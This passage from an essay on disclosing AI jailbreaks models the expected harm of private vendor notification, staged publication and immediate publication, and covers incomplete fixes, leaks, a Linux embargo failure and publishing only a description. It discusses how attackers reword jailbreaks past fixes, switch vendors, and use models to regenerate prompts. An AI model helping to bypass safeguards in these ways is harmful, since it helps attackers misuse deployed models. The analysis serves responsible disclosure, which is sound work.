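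The expected harm in each period is the number of days, multiplied by the daily value of the best vulnerable model and by the share of attackers who have the jailbreak. If the finder tells A and B and both fix their models on day 30, the harm over the first 30 days is 30 × 10 × 0.05 = 15. Attackers then turn to C for the remaining 60 days, which adds 60 × 4 × 0.05 = 12, for a total of 27. The table compares five choices over 90 days.

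| Finder's choice | Vendors' response | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | None | 90 × 10 × 0.05 | 45 |
| Tell A only | A fixes on day 30 | 15 + 60 × 9 × 0.05 | 42 |
| Tell A and B | Both fix on day 30 | 15 + 60 × 4 × 0.05 | 27 |
| Tell A and B, then publish on day 30 | A and B fix on day 30, C on day 40 | 15 + 10 × 4 × 0.6 | 39 |
| Publish at once | A and B fix on day 10, C on day 40 | 10 × 10 × 0.6 + 30 × 4 × 0.6 | 132 |

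Vendors A and B work three times as fast after immediate publication because the jailbreak is in public use. C needs 40 days to develop its own fix, but only 10 days after the staged publication because it can copy one that A and B have already tested.

Telling A alone reduces the harm by only 3, or about 7%, because attackers lose a model worth 10 and move to one worth 9. Telling B alone achieves nothing, since attackers were already using A's model. Telling both reduces the harm by 18, six times the sum of the separate effects.

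This also weakens each vendor's reasons to act. If A fixes its model, its new filter will also block some harmless requests. That fix prevents 3 units of harm if B does nothing, but 18 if B has already fixed its model. A vendor that can see its rivals are still vulnerable may reasonably delay its fix, and its rivals may reason the same way. Telling both vendors at once, and telling each that the other knows, removes that reason to wait.

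The result depends on A and B being nearly equal. If B's model were worth only 4, telling A alone would bring the harm down to 27, the same level as telling both does in the original example. The Fable 5 dispute was partly about whether Anthropic's model had such a lead. A finder therefore has to ask how far ahead the affected model is for the particular harm.

The example also assumes that every blocked attacker switches vendors. If half of them gave up when A's model refused, telling A alone would cut the harm to 28.5. The documented attackers mostly changed accounts or keys instead of vendors, so the assumption may be too pessimistic, though switching vendors is hard to detect.

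### The vendor that nobody can reach

Over the first 90 days, telling vendors A and B privately leads to less total harm (27) than staged publication, which means telling them first and then publishing (39). But vendor C never fixes its model under the private route, so harm continues at 0.2 a day, whereas under the staged route it stops on day 40. The private total reaches 39 on day 150, and from then on staged publication is better.

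Publication raises the share of attackers who have the jailbreak from 5% to 60%, which multiplies the daily harm by 12. Ten days of public exposure therefore do as much harm as 120 days of private exposure, so the date is day 150, which is 120 days after day 30. In general, publication is worthwhile only if it shortens a vendor's remaining exposure by a larger factor than it raises the daily harm. Publishing at once falls far short of this for A and B, because they would fix the problem only three times as fast while twelve times as many attackers would have the jailbreak.

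The ratio falls when more attackers already have the jailbreak. If private holders are 20% instead of 5%, publication multiplies the daily harm by only 3. Telling A and B privately then results in a total harm of 108 over 90 days, compared with 84 for staged publication. Cumulative harm under the two routes is equal on day 60. Even immediate publication results in less harm (132) than withholding the jailbreak (180) or telling only A (168).

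Staged publication becomes better within 90 days if the share is above 10%. A finder will seldom know whether it is, but can look for signs, such as similar prompts in forums or a second researcher reporting the same jailbreak. The share may also rise over time. If it rose steadily from 5% to 20% over the 90 days, the loss would be 58.5 for the private route and 46.5 for the staged route. A finder who chooses the private route should therefore set a date to reconsider it.

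A private channel to C would be better than either. If C could be told at the start and fixed its model on day 40, the total would be 17, lower than any figure in the table. An afternoon spent finding a contact at C may do more good than the finder's choice of when to publish. This works for an identifiable company, but not for thousands of unknown firms running downloaded models.

Publication also helps only if C responds. If C ignored the news, the total for the staged route would be 159 over 90 days, worse than publishing at once in the original example. At a private share of 5%, C would have to fix its model within 5 days of publication for staged publication to be the better choice by day 90. At 20%, it would have 20 days. Many small firms could not meet either deadline, and the vendors that are hardest to reach privately are probably also the slowest to act on public news.

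### Incomplete fixes

The example has so far assumed that every fix is complete. Shevlane and Dafoe identified this assumption as favourable to software, but most jailbreak fixes are incomplete. Suppose instead that one in ten of the attackers who have the jailbreak can reword it to get past any vendor's fix. That tenth keeps using A's model, while the rest use C's until C fixes it.

Telling A and B privately now gives a 90-day total of 28.8, up from 27, while staged publication gives 72.6, up from 39. The private total barely changes because few attackers have the jailbreak to reword. After publication, twelve times as many attackers have it, so there are also twelve times as many with the skill to reword it (a tenth of the group), and no later fix stops them. The staged total then stays higher than the private one, however long C would have stayed exposed.

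At a private share of 5%, staged publication eventually overtakes the private route only if fewer than about 3.5% of holders can get past the fixes. Peng and colleagues' filters cut the success rate of unseen variants to about 6.4% of its original level. That figure measures attempts rather than attackers, so it cannot directly replace the share of holders, but it suggests that the 3.5% limit is hard to meet. At a private share of 20%, staged publication overtakes the private route within 90 days if fewer than 9% of holders can get past the fixes.

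This gives a finder a reason to test the fixes against reworded versions of the jailbreak before agreeing to publish.

### Leaks and broken embargoes

Private reports can leak. Suppose the finder tells A and B, and the jailbreak becomes public on day 10. A and B hurry and finish their fixes on day 20, but C has no tested fix to copy and finishes on day 50. The harm is 5 before the leak, 60 from the leak until A fixes its model, and 72 from then until C fixes its own. The total is 137, slightly more than if the finder had published at once.

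Telling A and B is still better than telling nobody if the chance of causing such a leak is below about 16%. Adding C to the private group, where possible, is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a leak by less than about 8 percentage points. A handful of large companies with security teams should stay well within these limits, but several hundred recipients could easily exceed them.

A Linux case shows that embargoes can fail without a leak. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) recounts that Hyunwoo Kim reported two flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026. On 7 May he sent the details to a private list for coordinating fixes across Linux distributions. The same day, an unrelated third party published the details of one flaw and code to exploit it, and Kim released the rest with the distributions' agreement. The embargo was due to last until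 12 May. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* attributes the early end to someone finding the same bug independently. Help Net Security reported that one of the flaws was still unpatched in the kernel after the details were published.

Telling only a few vendors about a jailbreak reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't stop someone else from discovering the jailbreak independently. If that happens during the embargo, the vendors who weren't told are the least prepared. The risk of rediscovery is therefore a reason to tell more vendors sooner, and it may well be greater than the risk of a leak when the jailbreak is built from public parts.

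### Publishing the idea without working text

A finder can also publish a description of the method and keep the working prompt private, which changes the 60% in the example. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* supports the idea that the form of publication matters. It compared software flaws disclosed in full with those handled by limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets.

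Suppose that only 15% of attackers can rebuild the jailbreak from a description. If the finder tells A and B privately and publishes the description on day 30, and C still fixes its model on day 40, the harm is 15 + 10 × 4 × 0.15 = 21, compared with 27 for the private route and 39 for publishing working text. Publishing the description does less harm than the private route as long as fewer than 30% of attackers can rebuild the jailbreak from it.

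The advantage shrinks if C also finds a description harder to use. Without the prompt, its engineers can't test their fix against the attack, so they may work more slowly or block the wrong thing. At 15%, the private route becomes the better choice over the 90 days if C takes more than 20 days after publication to fix the problem. The finder can help by offering the full prompt to any vendor that asks and proves its identity, as Barton-Cooper did.

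The 15% share may rise. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication without code often prompts further work that makes the method easier to apply. Bagnall expects language models to make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or announcement, so he considers simultaneous patching more important than before. An attacker could similarly ask a capable model or agent to turn a general description of a jailbreak into many candidate prompts and try them all. A finder can estimate the share beforehand by giving the draft description and an agent to a colleague who has not seen the prompt, and timing how long they take to rebuild it. If they rebuild it in an afternoon, the finder should treat the description as if it were the working prompt.
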